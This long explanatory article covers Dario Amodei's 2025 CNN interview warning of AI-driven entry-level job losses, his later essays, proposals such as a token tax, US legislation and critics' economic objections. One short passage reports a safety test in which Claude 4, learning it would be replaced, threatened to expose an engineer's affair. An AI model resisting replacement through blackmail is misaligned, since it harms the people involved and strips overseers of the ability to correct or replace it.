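# Dario Amodei's 2025 CNN interview with Anderson Cooper on AI and white-collar job loss

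## What Amodei said on CNN, and his argument for it

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. On 29 May 2025 he told CNN's Anderson Cooper that AI might take over the work of junior office staff faster than they could adapt. A day earlier, the news site Axios had published a starker version of the same warning, with numbers and dates, and CNN's coverage sometimes mixed the two.

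Before co-founding Anthropic in 2021, Amodei led research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under Sam Altman, who still runs the company. The interview ran for about ten minutes on *Anderson Cooper 360°*, Cooper's weeknight news programme.

An entry-level white-collar job is a junior office or professional post, such as first-year analyst, paralegal or junior programmer. Amodei gave no official definition or count of such jobs. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force (people working or looking for work) that has no job, so it excludes people who have given up looking. Augmentation means using AI to help a person do a task, while automation means using AI to do the task in the person's place.

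### The forecast in Axios and the interview on CNN

Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in the week before the interview and advertised one of them as able to work alone for almost seven hours. On Wednesday 28 May Axios published its conversation with Amodei. Its *Behind the Curtain* column said AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and could also "spike unemployment to 10-20%" within one to five years. The reporters were paraphrasing Amodei. The only figure for joblessness they quoted directly comes from a scenario he described, in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year, the budget balances "and 20% of people don't have jobs". Taken literally, that isn't an unemployment rate, because it would include pensioners, though he presumably meant something close to one.

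Counted from publication, the window opens in May 2026 and closes in May 2030.

Losing half of all entry-level office jobs would not by itself raise US unemployment to 20%, the top of Amodei's range, unless most office work counts as entry-level. Unemployment was about 4% at the time. If everyone who lost such a job stayed unemployed and nobody else lost work, the rate would rise by half the share of the labour force in those jobs. Reaching 10% would take a rise of six points, so the jobs would have to make up 12% of the labour force, which is imaginable on a loose definition of entry-level. Reaching 20% would take a rise of sixteen points and a share of 32%. The higher figure therefore also requires heavy losses among experienced staff, or knock-on effects through the wider economy. Amodei did not explain that step to Axios or on CNN.

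Cooper recorded his interview the next evening, just before going on air. In the transcript of CNN's *Anderson Cooper 360 Degrees* (2025), Cooper gave the 10–20% range in a trailer, in his introduction and in his first question, which was how soon this might happen. Amodei did not repeat the numbers or disown them. He asked to "back up a little bit", talked about how fast the technology was improving, and said that the impact was "hard to estimate". Later he allowed that things might turn out all right, though he thought it too optimistic to count on that. He came closest to endorsing a number when Cooper read him the scenario with 20% of people out of work. He replied, "That's exactly what I was getting to," and went on to say that he agreed about the benefits.

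So a viewer who had not read Axios heard Cooper state a precise forecast and Amodei make a vaguer, more hedged case for worrying about it. CNN then misstated the forecast on its website. The page for its video clip *AI entrepreneur warns of potential future job losses* has a headline in which Amodei tells Cooper that AI could wipe out "all" white-collar entry-level jobs, although the forecast was half.

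Several of the interview's best-known lines do not appear in the segment that aired that night. *Why this leading AI CEO is warning the tech could cause mass unemployment*, which CNN business writer Clare Duffy published before the broadcast, draws on the fuller conversation and includes remarks that the programme's editors left out. Maruf's *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's CNN interview* also includes omitted remarks. *CNN This Morning* aired one of the missing clips on 30 May (CNN, 2025).

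| Remark missing from the 29 May segment | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| It is "eerie" how little the public and politicians grasp | Maruf; broadcast by CNN on 30 May |
| "We can't just sleepwalk into it" | Maruf |
| "I don't think we can stop this bus" | Duffy |
| AI is starting to beat people at "almost all intellectual tasks" | Duffy; Maruf |
| About 60% of use is augmentation and 40% automation | Duffy; Maruf, both in paraphrase |
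| The list of junior skills that AI can already supply | Maruf |

### The argument he made to Cooper

Put the broadcast and the written reports together and a fairly complete argument emerges.

Amodei's argument starts from the rate of improvement. He said that a couple of years earlier, AI models were perhaps as good as a smart high-school student, and that now they were as good as a smart college student and "reaching past that". The comparison is loose, because he cited no test results on air and a program can outscore a student on an exam without being able to do a job for a week. But he chose it because smart college students are roughly the people firms hire into junior posts.

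He then argued that current models could do the tasks such jobs require. As Maruf quotes him, these include summarising a document, analysing a pile of sources and turning them into a report, and writing computer code. This part of his argument is stronger because it concerns particular tasks that anyone can test the models on. It leaves open how much of a junior's job consists of those tasks, and how much of it is learning to be a senior.

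Amodei cited Anthropic's data on how people use Claude as evidence of a shift towards automation. He said about 60% of that use was augmentation and 40% automation, with automation growing. He had told Axios that the shift towards automation would come in "as little as a couple of years or less". The 60/40 figure describes how people who chose to use one company's product used it, and does not measure what share of jobs AI could fill. A programmer who hands Claude an entire bug to fix counts towards automation but is still employed. Neither CNN report gives an earlier figure for comparison, so readers have to rely on Amodei's word for the trend.

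Finally, Amodei contrasted AI with earlier technologies, telling Cooper that this boom is "bigger and it's broader and it's moving faster than anything has before". He concluded, more mildly than the headlines, that people will adapt, "but they may not adapt fast enough", and that there may be a painful period of adjustment. His argument depends on whether jobs disappear faster than people can adapt. If firms stopped hiring junior analysts over twenty years, for example, retirements and students' changing choices would absorb most of the shock, but if it took only three years, many people would finish training for jobs that no longer existed.

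Cooper pressed Amodei on this point by reading out a passage from *The Intelligence Age*, Altman's September 2024 essay. Altman expected significant change in labour markets, good and bad, but thought most jobs would change more slowly than most people think. He added that "nobody is looking back at the past wishing they were a lamplighter", and that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable. Amodei agreed that AI could make the economy grow much faster than it does now. But he questioned Altman's confidence that people would adjust, because everyone he had talked to thought this change looked faster and harder to adapt to.

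Altman's lamplighter example is a weaker reply to Amodei than it looks, because the two men were mostly talking about different periods. Altman asks how the change will look after a hundred years, while Amodei was worried about the next five. Prosperity a century later does little to help a lamplighter pay his rent now. Their real disagreement is over Altman's other remark, that jobs will change slowly, which evidence can settle.

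Amodei also worried about what job loss would do to democracy. Cooper had asked about inequality, and about what his own children, aged five and three, would grow up aspiring to if machines did everything better. On inequality, Amodei argued that ordinary people have some leverage over those who govern them because the economy needs their work. Without that leverage, it becomes harder to make democracy function and to stop power from concentrating in a few hands. On this view, a generous welfare payment would not fully repair the damage, because the recipient would have an income but no bargaining power. The segment as broadcast did not include an answer to the question about the children.

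Cooper observed that the warning hardly seemed to be in Amodei's interest, though critics have since argued that it works as advertising. Amodei defended building AI anyway, saying that the benefits were massive and that society had to find a way of getting them while preventing the harms. He also said that stopping would achieve nothing. Six or seven American companies were building the technology, he said, and if Anthropic quit tomorrow the others would carry on; if they all quit, China would win. This is a decent argument that one firm's abstention would not save the jobs, but it is a weaker defence of taking part, because it assumes that another strong competitor doesn't make the others develop AI faster.

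Cooper also asked about a safety test in which Claude 4, after learning that engineers were about to replace it, threatened to expose one engineer's extramarital affair. Amodei compared the test to driving a car whose brakes had been tampered with on the iciest road available, and said the model did not behave this way in actual use.

Amodei advised citizens to learn to use AI so that they aren't caught off guard, and lawmakers to pay attention and consider, among other things, a tax on AI companies.

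### The fuller case: *60 Minutes* and *The Adolescence of Technology*

Cooper interviewed Amodei again on 16 November 2025 for *60 Minutes*, the CBS news magazine, where he is also a correspondent. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei still believed that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and drive up unemployment within five years. He now added a condition, saying that "without intervention" it was hard to imagine that there would be no significant impact on jobs. He again expected the impact to be broad and faster than with previous technology. Anthropic's researchers had meanwhile found that Claude was completing more of its users' tasks outright, the shift from augmentation to automation that Amodei had described in May. When Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman to make such major decisions,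 Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," as Rogelberg reported in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (2025).

Amodei explained his reasoning more fully in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay he published on 26 January 2026. Most of it concerns other dangers, such as AI systems that act against their makers or help terrorists and dictators, but he gives a long passage to jobs, partly because he felt that people had misread him. Some had accused him of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. Others had overlooked the one-to-five-year window and thought he was saying that AI was already displacing workers, which he agreed it probably was not.

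He begins with farming, as an example of how workers normally adapt to new technology. At first a new tool, such as a better plough, speeds up part of the job; labour productivity (output per hour worked) rises, and wages rise with it. Then machines such as the threshing machine take over whole parts of the work, and the farmer concentrates on what is left. Even when machines do 90% of the job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource more efficient to use can raise total demand for it. Here the resource is human labour. Eventually the machines do nearly everything, and farm employment collapses. Some 250 years ago 90% of Americans lived on farms, and now a low single-digit percentage do. Yet the workers found jobs in factories and later in offices, and the economy returned to full employment.

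The middle stage depends on a condition that Amodei passes over quickly. If each worker can produce ten times as much, employers need the same number of workers only if customers want ten times the output. When machines do 99% of the job, customers must want a hundred times the output. So the paradox can protect workers for a long time in a trade where demand is elastic, meaning that buyers want much more when the price falls, but hardly at all in one where it isn't. Much of the later debate depends on whether demand for legal work or programming is elastic. By the following spring, Amodei was giving the paradox more weight, as Lichtenberg reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026).

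In January, though, he would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the farming pattern, and he gave four reasons.

Amodei's first reason is the speed of AI progress. In two years, he writes, AI models went from barely completing a single line of code to writing all or nearly all of the code for some people, including engineers at Anthropic. He adds in a footnote that writing all the code is not the same as doing a software engineer's whole job, which also involves testing, managing systems and deciding what to build. He also concedes that speed alone is not enough to support his argument, because a fast change makes the transition more painful but gives no reason to think that employment won't recover afterwards.

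The reason to doubt a recovery is what he calls cognitive breadth, and most of the weight rests here. Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law demand different knowledge but rather similar general abilities. A technology that upset only one of the three would leave the other two as places to go. AI threatens all of them together. It also threatens the jobs that don't exist yet. Displaced farmhands could work in factories because a threshing machine can't run a loom, whereas an AI with the general mental profile of a human being would be good at the new work as well. Amodei's phrase for this is a "general labor substitute for humans". The economist Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia had made the same point to Duffy back in May 2025, adding that machines would probably learn the new jobs faster than people. If the premise is true the conclusion is hard to escape. Whether it is true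 yet is another matter, and Fortune (2026) set against it the finding of Anthropic's own economist, Peter McCrory, that unemployment had not worsened for workers with high exposure to AI relative to others. (Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do, or is seen to be doing; studies measure it differently.)

His third reason is that AI seems to advance from lower to higher levels of ability across many tasks. Anthropic's models went from mediocre coder to strong coder to very strong coder, and he saw the same progression starting in office work generally. Weavers replaced by a machine can learn another skill, but if AI replaces everybody below a certain level of intellectual ability, those people can't readily change their level. Amodei fears an "underclass" of people who are unemployed or very badly paid. He notes that computers set a mild precedent, since some economists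 believe they widened wage inequality by favouring skilled workers.

This argument fits a little awkwardly with the forecast it is meant to support. Junior lawyers and analysts generally lack experience, not intellectual ability, and they can gain experience as long as employers are still hiring. Amodei's ladder of intellectual ability is different from the career ladder, so we can't automatically infer from his argument which career levels would lose jobs.

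The last of the four concerns the gaps that new machines usually leave for people to fill. If a machine makes widgets but people still have to load the raw material, and loading takes 1% of the effort that making widgets by hand did, the same workers can make a hundred times as many widgets and keep their jobs. AI has gaps too, but its developers measure them with every release, collect tasks that show the weakness and train the next model on those tasks. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. Many people thought this was a permanent limitation, but developers soon fixed it. AI may therefore pass through the comfortable middle stage of the farming story too quickly for anyone to enjoy it. This process is real, but Amodei is generalising from experience when he says that "pretty much every such weakness" gets fixed quickly, often within months, and a list of the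 weaknesses that lasted would help test his claim.

Amodei also responds to the common suggestions that people will move into physical work or into jobs that need a human touch. He says machines already do much of the physical work and better AI will speed up the development of robots. He is less sure about jobs that need a human touch, but he points out that many people already find it easier to discuss their troubles with an AI than with a therapist, and he doubts there are enough such jobs for nearly everyone.

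Comparative advantage is a subtler objection. In standard trade theory, two parties gain from specialising even if one is better at everything, because the better one's time is scarce and it pays to leave some tasks to the other. By the same logic, humans would always have something to sell. Amodei accepts the theory but doesn't find it reassuring. If an AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, the small cost of dealing with the person may exceed the gain. Even where it doesn't, the wage may be very low, and the theory doesn't guarantee that anyone could live on it.

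The remaining objection is that firms will be slow to adopt AI whatever it can do. Amodei partly agrees. He gave the job forecast up to five years because many businesses would lag, though he thought what he calls powerful AI might be only one or two years away. By this he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work unsupervised for days or weeks. He thinks delay "merely" buys time and that start-ups will either help slow companies adopt AI or take their customers.

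He writes at one point in these passages that AI could "displace" half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but a few paragraphs later, and again in a footnote, he writes that AI will have "disrupted" half of them. The two predictions differ, because AI could change every hour of a paralegal's working day without eliminating the job. In the version that Axios printed, and that Amodei did not correct when Cooper read it to him, the jobs disappeared. His restatement also omits the unemployment figure.

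## Why Amodei called government unprepared, and what he proposed

In May 2025, Amodei complained that government was unaware of the likely job losses from AI and not candid about them, and both complaints come across more sharply in print than on air. Axios quoted him as saying "Most of them are unaware that this is about to happen". The quote follows a passage in which the reporters criticise lawmakers, chief executives and workers, so "them" could mean any of these groups. It was the reporters who called most members of Congress "woefully uninformed". Amodei also wanted AI companies and government to stop "sugar-coating" the likely job losses, which implies that they knew the outlook was worse than they said.

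The two complaints apply to different people. The complaint about sugar-coating fits other leading AI executives, who the reporters said had privately admitted the same fear to them, but not a senator who has never thought about AI and jobs.

Amodei was gentler in the segment CNN broadcast. He said lawmakers should "really, really, really be aware of these issues" and that nobody would prevent the harm "just by saying everything's going to be OK".

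### The proposals of May 2025

Amodei had about a minute on air to discuss remedies. Axios printed a longer list, which its reporters introduced as ideas "distilled from our conversations with Anthropic and others", so only the ideas they attribute to him by name are certainly his.

| Proposal | Broadcast interview | Printed article |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to use AI | Amodei's advice to citizens | Reporters' list: show workers how AI can augment their tasks |
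| Publish data on AI and work | Amodei: Anthropic is "trying very hard" to do so | Amodei hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's index of how people use Claude |
| Inform Congress | Amodei, in general terms | Reporters' list: formal briefings or a joint committee on AI |
| Retrain workers | Absent | Reporters' list |
| Tax AI companies | Amodei "wouldn't exclude" it | Amodei: taxes "on people like me", and maybe on AI companies |
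| A 3% token tax | Absent | Amodei |

Amodei recommended that citizens learn to use AI "at least in the short term, at least for now". Doing so may well help one paralegal keep a job that another would have got, but it doesn't increase the number of paralegal jobs. The tax is the only one of his proposals that would pay for large-scale help.

### What a token tax would raise

Amodei suggested a "token tax", in which the government would take perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn when people use their models, and redistribute it. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one, and AI companies commonly charge business customers by the token. Despite its name, the tax would apply to revenue rather than tokens. One practical advantage is that it would reach AI companies that don't make a profit. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax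 AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

The sums are small so far. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing. At that pace, 3% of its revenue would be about $2 billion a year. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so at 10% unemployment, the bottom of Amodei's range, Anthropic's payment would come to roughly $120 a year for each unemployed person.

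The Axios reporters themselves added that the tax could raise "trillions of dollars" if AI's power races ahead as Amodei expects, but they didn't say over what period. To raise $1 trillion in one year at 3%, AI companies would need about $33 trillion in revenue, roughly the size of the whole US economy and some 490 times Anthropic's current annual pace. Raising $1 trillion over ten years would require average revenue of $3.3 trillion a year, which is easier to imagine.

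AI companies also sell abroad, and an economy growing at 10% a year, as in Amodei's scenario, would double in a little over seven years. Even then, a 3% levy would raise $1 trillion a year only if AI revenue equaled half of the doubled economy. Paying 17 million unemployed people $20,000 each would cost less, at $340 billion a year, but covering it would take about $11 trillion of AI revenue, which is also out of reach for now. Either the rate would have to be much higher or the token tax could be only one of several sources of money.

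### The proposals of June 2026

A year later Amodei had a much longer list of proposals. On 10 June 2026 he published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Anthropic released an Economic Policy Framework alongside it. His complaint was now mainly about slowness, and he compared the political system to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He found many policymakers more open to action but worried that their first steps were "at least a year out of step" with the technology. He also conceded that good policy had been hard to design in earlier years, "even if there had been the will to act", because AI's radical effects had not yet appeared. This partly excuses the government he had criticised in 2025.

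Amodei's proposals for jobs were better official statistics, incentives to keep people in work and, if the demand for labour fell permanently, long-term income support. The incentives include wage insurance, which makes up part of the loss when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. For example, if a paralegal on $70,000 can find only a $50,000 job, a scheme covering half the loss would pay her $10,000 a year for a limited time. Amodei accepted that such measures have costs and make markets less efficient, but expected AI's productivity gains to offset them. He thought helping people find meaning and purpose was ultimately more important than supporting them financially, but that policy could do little to help with this directly beyond giving people time to adapt.

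The framework, by Anthropic (2026), ties its measures to the unemployment rate, which stood at 4.3% when it came out.

| Unemployment | Main measure | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts, eventually for all working-age adults, which could hold shares in AI companies | Wage insurance; easier occupational licensing; tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff; training grants; better job matching |
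| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically in every state | Help for the worst-hit industries; monthly payments to people who have exhausted their benefits or can't find a first job |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support that moves towards a common floor | Public investment in work such as care and teaching; as candidates only, new taxes, basic income and public wealth funds |

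Anthropic acknowledges that these measures have limits. It cites American evidence that wage insurance raises employment enough to pay for itself, but less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. Traditional government retraining has a mixed record, while short programmes tied to particular employers have done better. Tax credits for keeping staff can prop up weak firms and invite fraud. The investment accounts, the main measure at 5%, would do nothing for people who lose their jobs soon, because the money needs years to grow.

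The thresholds don't fit Amodei's own warning well. American unemployment insurance generally requires a record of recent earnings, so a graduate who never gets a first job can't claim it. Anthropic proposes monthly payments for such people, but only once unemployment reaches around 10%, and a collapse in junior hiring might never push the national rate that high. If entry-level office jobs made up 4% of the labour force and half of them vanished, unemployment would rise by two points, to a little over 6%. Anthropic also tells governments to watch other signals, such as wages and the share of people in the labour force, but sets no thresholds for them.

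The token tax also became a lower priority. In May 2025 Amodei had called it "a reasonable solution to the problem". In the framework, levies on AI use appear only in the most extreme scenario, among mechanisms that Anthropic is "not yet ready to advocate". That scenario requires unemployment to exceed a historical peak, but Anthropic doesn't say which one. If it means the Great Depression, when about a quarter of the labour force was out of work, even the 20% at the top of Amodei's forecast would not be enough. Amodei is somewhat firmer in his essay, where he says that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income. Still, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) has a headline that makes the offer sound more definite than it was.

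Anthropic went further, saying that once unemployment reached about 10%, it would support regulations and incentives to control how fast firms displace workers, provided every firm faced the same rules. It argues that common rules are needed because a company that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. Amodei had used the same reasoning with Cooper to defend continuing to develop AI.

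In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an announcement that shares the essay's title, Anthropic also committed $200 million of its own money to research on promising policies and $150 million to a fellowship programme for people early in their careers. A 3% levy on its revenue would have raised more than this $350 million total in the third quarter alone.

### Objections to taxing AI use

If AI reduces what employers spend on wages, it also shrinks the tax base, because about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from labour. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood make this point in Brookings' *Future tax policy*. They accept that the government may need new sources of money, but they would tax AI services sold to final consumers and exempt the AI that businesses use in production. A tax on business use raises costs at every stage. A manufacturer pays it on its design software, its supplier pays it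 on accounting, and the customer pays for both. Amodei's proposed tax would fall on all paid use, so this objection applies to it. Korinek has an unpaid role at Anthropic, Amodei's company.

Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel raise a different problem in the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*. A tax heavy enough to slow AI down would shrink the activity it taxes, so a tax that raises serious money can't slow AI much. At 3%, the token tax is clearly better suited to raising money. A firm that replaces a $60,000 analyst with $5,000 worth of AI would pay an extra $150, which would hardly affect its decision. But if the aim is revenue, Gordon and Patel consider heavier taxes on income from capital, or a broad tax on consumption, better options.

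Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, suggested that correcting the existing tax code could work better than a new tax on computing power, PYMNTS reported. Under the current code, a company that replaces workers with machines pays less tax in total, partly because it stops paying payroll taxes. Correcting this would directly affect the choice between a person and a machine, while a small levy on AI revenue would have little effect on it.

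Others doubt that the problem calls for a new tax. Writing for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, Bunn and Muresiano argue in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (2026) that the tax code doesn't need an "apocalypse clause". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), expects AI-driven growth to create jobs and favors training and better unemployment insurance instead. A tax whose rate rises only if unemployment does could answer these objections, but it would still need a starting rate, and somebody would have to decide how much of the unemployment was due to AI.

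Tokens are also hard to define for tax purposes, as Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* notes. Taxing revenue avoids most of this problem, but then someone must decide how much of an office-software subscription counts as AI revenue when the AI is bundled with the rest of the software.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) offer the most direct defence in *Position*, where they argue for a surcharge at the point of sale. They say governments could enforce it through existing systems for overseeing AI computing power, and that it would capture value where people use AI. The second point is a good reply to the fear that a tax would drive developers abroad, because a company that moved its headquarters would still owe tax on its American sales. That point doesn't resolve Korinek and Lockwood's objection to taxing business use.

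### What Washington and the states have done

Congress has paid much more attention to AI and jobs since May 2025, but it has passed none of the main bills on the subject. In November 2025, Democrat Mark Warner and Republican Josh Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which would make major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. The Senate referred it to committee. Three House members introduced a version in June 2026, and neither bill had become law by 3 December, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Hawley had certainly heard of Amodei's warning, since he justified the bill by saying that "experts project" unemployment of 10–20% within five years.

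A second bipartisan bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, got a Senate hearing in July 2026. It would add questions about AI to federal surveys and require the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). The White House's AI Action Plan had already recommended such a hub in July 2025, along with rapid retraining for displaced workers.

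Other bills would spend money:

- The House bill closest to Amodei's token tax, introduced in August 2026 by the Democrat Greg Casar and two colleagues, would charge major AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%, and the proceeds would create jobs in areas such as construction and child care. Anthropic did not answer when Fortune asked whether it supported such taxes, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.
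- Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in them.
- Senator Ron Wyden's bill of October 2026 would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks once the jobless rate reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now, as Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reported. It resembles Anthropic's main measure for 10% unemployment, with an earlier trigger.

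On the day Anthropic published its framework, President Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", and predicted that the public would become "very rich". Huamani's report of the remarks includes no mechanism or amount. A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on vetting advanced AI systems before release, but it dealt with national security.

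The new laws have come from the states. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one that will require employers to give notice when AI is responsible for mass layoffs, from July 2027. Connecticut's law, in force since October 2026, also requires employers' layoff notices to address the role of AI. New York's labour department had already added a question about AI to its layoff notices in 2025. Giella reports that no employer filed a notice citing AI in the following year, so either AI wasn't causing mass layoffs in New York or employers weren't disclosing it.

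Layoff notices may also be the wrong way to track AI's effect on jobs. Axios described a sequence in which firms first stop advertising new jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and only later dismiss anyone. A law about layoffs would miss the first two steps, the ones that shut out beginners. The federal reporting bill appears better designed in this respect, since Sara Jacobs, one of its House sponsors, says the data would also cover shifts in hiring.

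The charge of ignorance is therefore much weaker than it was in May 2025. Some of the remaining inaction may reflect informed doubt, because the experts at the July hearing largely played down mass unemployment and worried more about how people would acquire skills. The charge of unpreparedness holds up better, and the best evidence for it doesn't depend on AI forecasts. During the pandemic, many states' outdated computer systems couldn't handle the number of unemployment claims and took months to deliver the emergency extensions Congress had approved. Anthropic notes that many states still run such systems. Extending benefits for longer would be of limited use to people who had to wait months for the money.

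## The critics' objections and the replies to them

How much government should spend on preparing depends on how likely Amodei's forecast is. Critics attacked the forecast within days, some questioning his motives and others his economics.

### No research, and a product to sell

Allison Morrow questioned Amodei's motives in CNN's Nightcap newsletter the same week. If the head of a soda company announced that soda-making technology was about to ruin the world economy, she wrote, people would think he was lying or detached from reality. Amodei had cited no research for his 50% figure, and he gave it days after Anthropic released a major update to Claude. An employer who believes that a program can do half of all junior office work has a good reason to buy it. Morrow said the warnings felt "more like an ad than a PSA" (public service announcement), and she wanted AI companies to show their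 work.

She was right about the research. Even Amodei's long essay of January 2026, which gives reasons to expect heavy losses, contains no calculation behind the 50% figure. Her view that chatbots could write "dumb emails" and summarise documents but quickly hit their limits has held up less well. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes an OpenAI test built from real professional tasks that took people seven hours on average. On 220 of those tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as equal to or better than a professional's 83% of the time. The tasks were clearly specified, so the result doesn't show that the model could hold down a job, but it does show that the model can do much more than write simple emails.

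The futurist Tracey Follows told Duffy, in *Why this leading AI CEO is warning*, that the message was partly truth-telling and partly reputation management, because if unemployment did reach 20%, Anthropic could say that it had warned everyone. A year later, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) returned to the sales motive in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*: "Fear, it turns out, is the ultimate sales pitch." By the middle of 2026 both Amodei and Altman sounded more cheerful about jobs. Olson, in *The AI jobs crisis no one is talking about*, found the timing convenient, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Businesses might like the idea of cutting labour costs, but pension funds worry about a regulatory backlash.

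Amodei had two replies. He told both Axios and CNN that taxing AI companies was not in his economic interest. This is true but doesn't prove much, since a warning that lifted Anthropic's sales by 4% would more than pay for a 3% levy, which Congress hasn't passed. His better reply, to Axios, was that sceptics who call the warning hype should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" Preparing for a disaster can make sense even when it is unlikely. But false alarms do harm too. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued in May 2026 that apocalyptic warnings can create shortages of critical workers (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). A student who hears that programming is doomed may train for something else, and if the forecast is wrong, employers will be short of programmers.

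None of this settles whether the forecast is true. A sales motive gives Amodei a reason to predict job losses whether or not they are coming, so his word alone should count for little, but that is no reason to think the jobs are safe. The theory that he says whatever sells also doesn't easily explain why, in June 2026, Anthropic published plans for unemployment above historical peaks while it was preparing to go public. In February, Olson (2026) had sensibly suggested putting evidence before testimony by watching hiring rates, productivity statistics and rigorous studies, and she allowed that AI's impact could be both overhyped and real.

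### New jobs for old

The entrepreneur Mark Cuban thought Amodei had overlooked earlier losses of office jobs. America once had more than two million secretaries, he wrote on the social network Bluesky, as well as separate employees to take dictation. He called these workers "the original white collar displacements" and expected new companies with new jobs to increase total employment this time too. The long-run record supports him. Tawil notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940.

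But that took 78 years, and Amodei is worried about the next five. Anton Korinek's reply to Duffy, that AI could do the new jobs too, would apply even over a longer period. Cuban's example doesn't answer this, because a word processor couldn't do a web designer's job. But Korinek's reply holds only if AI can do nearly all of a new job. If AI can do only most of it, people will still be needed for the rest, and their role may grow.

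This is the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century British economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines raised total coal consumption. In January 2026, Amodei doubted that this effect would protect workers from AI for long. In May, on stage with JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, he sounded more hopeful, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% "kind of expands to be 100%" of what people do.

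Suppose a junior lawyer spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week searching documents and four hours explaining the results to clients. If AI takes over the searching, she can spend the whole week with clients and serve ten times as many. A firm with ten such lawyers will keep them all if it finds ten times the work. If lower fees only triple the work in the first two years, the firm needs three of them. The other seven may be in demand eventually, but they need an income until then.

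Amodei allowed for this in a caveat, saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that straining a system more than usual can produce "weird behaviors" and big disruption. Lichtenberg considers this a serious qualification, since markets need time to discover new demand and workers need time to retrain. He also notes that different people may do the remaining 10% of the work. If AI makes legal services cheaper and people buy more of them, partners may do very well while first-year associates lose the document review they used to do. The number of lawyers could therefore rise even if Amodei's forecast about junior ones came true.

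Altman had used a more extreme version of the argument in June 2025, on the Hard Fork podcast. He said that the world wants far more code than anyone can write, and imagined companies with ten times as many people making a hundred times as much product and earning thirty times as much money. That would mean the price of each unit falls by 70% and customers buy a hundred times as many. Demand for software might conceivably grow that much, but demand for auditing won't, because a company needs only one set of audited accounts a year however cheap they become. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant. Productivity rises, but customers don't buy more groceries just because the checkout is automatic, so the shop employs fewer people.

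### Does the arithmetic work?

Amodei's scenario, in which the economy grows at 10% a year while 20% of people have no job, seemed contradictory to Morrow, so she asked the labour economist Aaron Sojourner about it. He said there was a theory behind it "if you squint really hard", but that it required labour productivity to jump by about 30%.

His figure is easy to check. Out of every 100 people in the labour force, about 96 now have jobs, and at 20% unemployment 80 would. For those 80 to produce 10% more than the 96 did, each must produce 32% more (1.10 × 96 ÷ 80 = 1.32). This calculation treats 20% without jobs as an unemployment rate and assumes that hours per worker stay the same. Sojourner called the idea "wildly unprecedented" and compared it with productivity growth of 2% to 3% when computers spread through workplaces in the 1980s and 1990s.

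Those are annual rates, however, and Amodei allowed up to five years, so the comparison depends on how long the change takes. If the economy grew by 10% every year for five years while unemployment climbed to 20%, output per worker would have to rise by 93%, or about 14% a year. That would indeed be unprecedented. But if the economy didn't grow at all, output per worker would have to rise by only 20%, or just under 4% a year. With 10% unemployment and no growth, it would have to rise by 1.3% a year, which is slower than in Sojourner's computer era. His objection is therefore strong against the prediction of a booming economy with mass joblessness, but very weak against the unemployment forecast by itself, because unemployment could reach 20% without a boom.

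Morrow also asked who would buy the extra output if so many people had no wages. Investors could buy some of it, companies could buy more data centres, and government could tax those who gained and give money to everyone else. Without enough of that spending, firms couldn't sell what AI helped them make, and the boom would stall while unemployment remained.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put the US labour force at 170.7 million people in October 2026, with 163.6 million employed and 7.1 million unemployed. An unemployment rate of 10% would mean about 10 million more unemployed people, and 20% would mean about 27 million more. For comparison, about 22.5 million people lost their jobs because of the pandemic in the spring of 2020.

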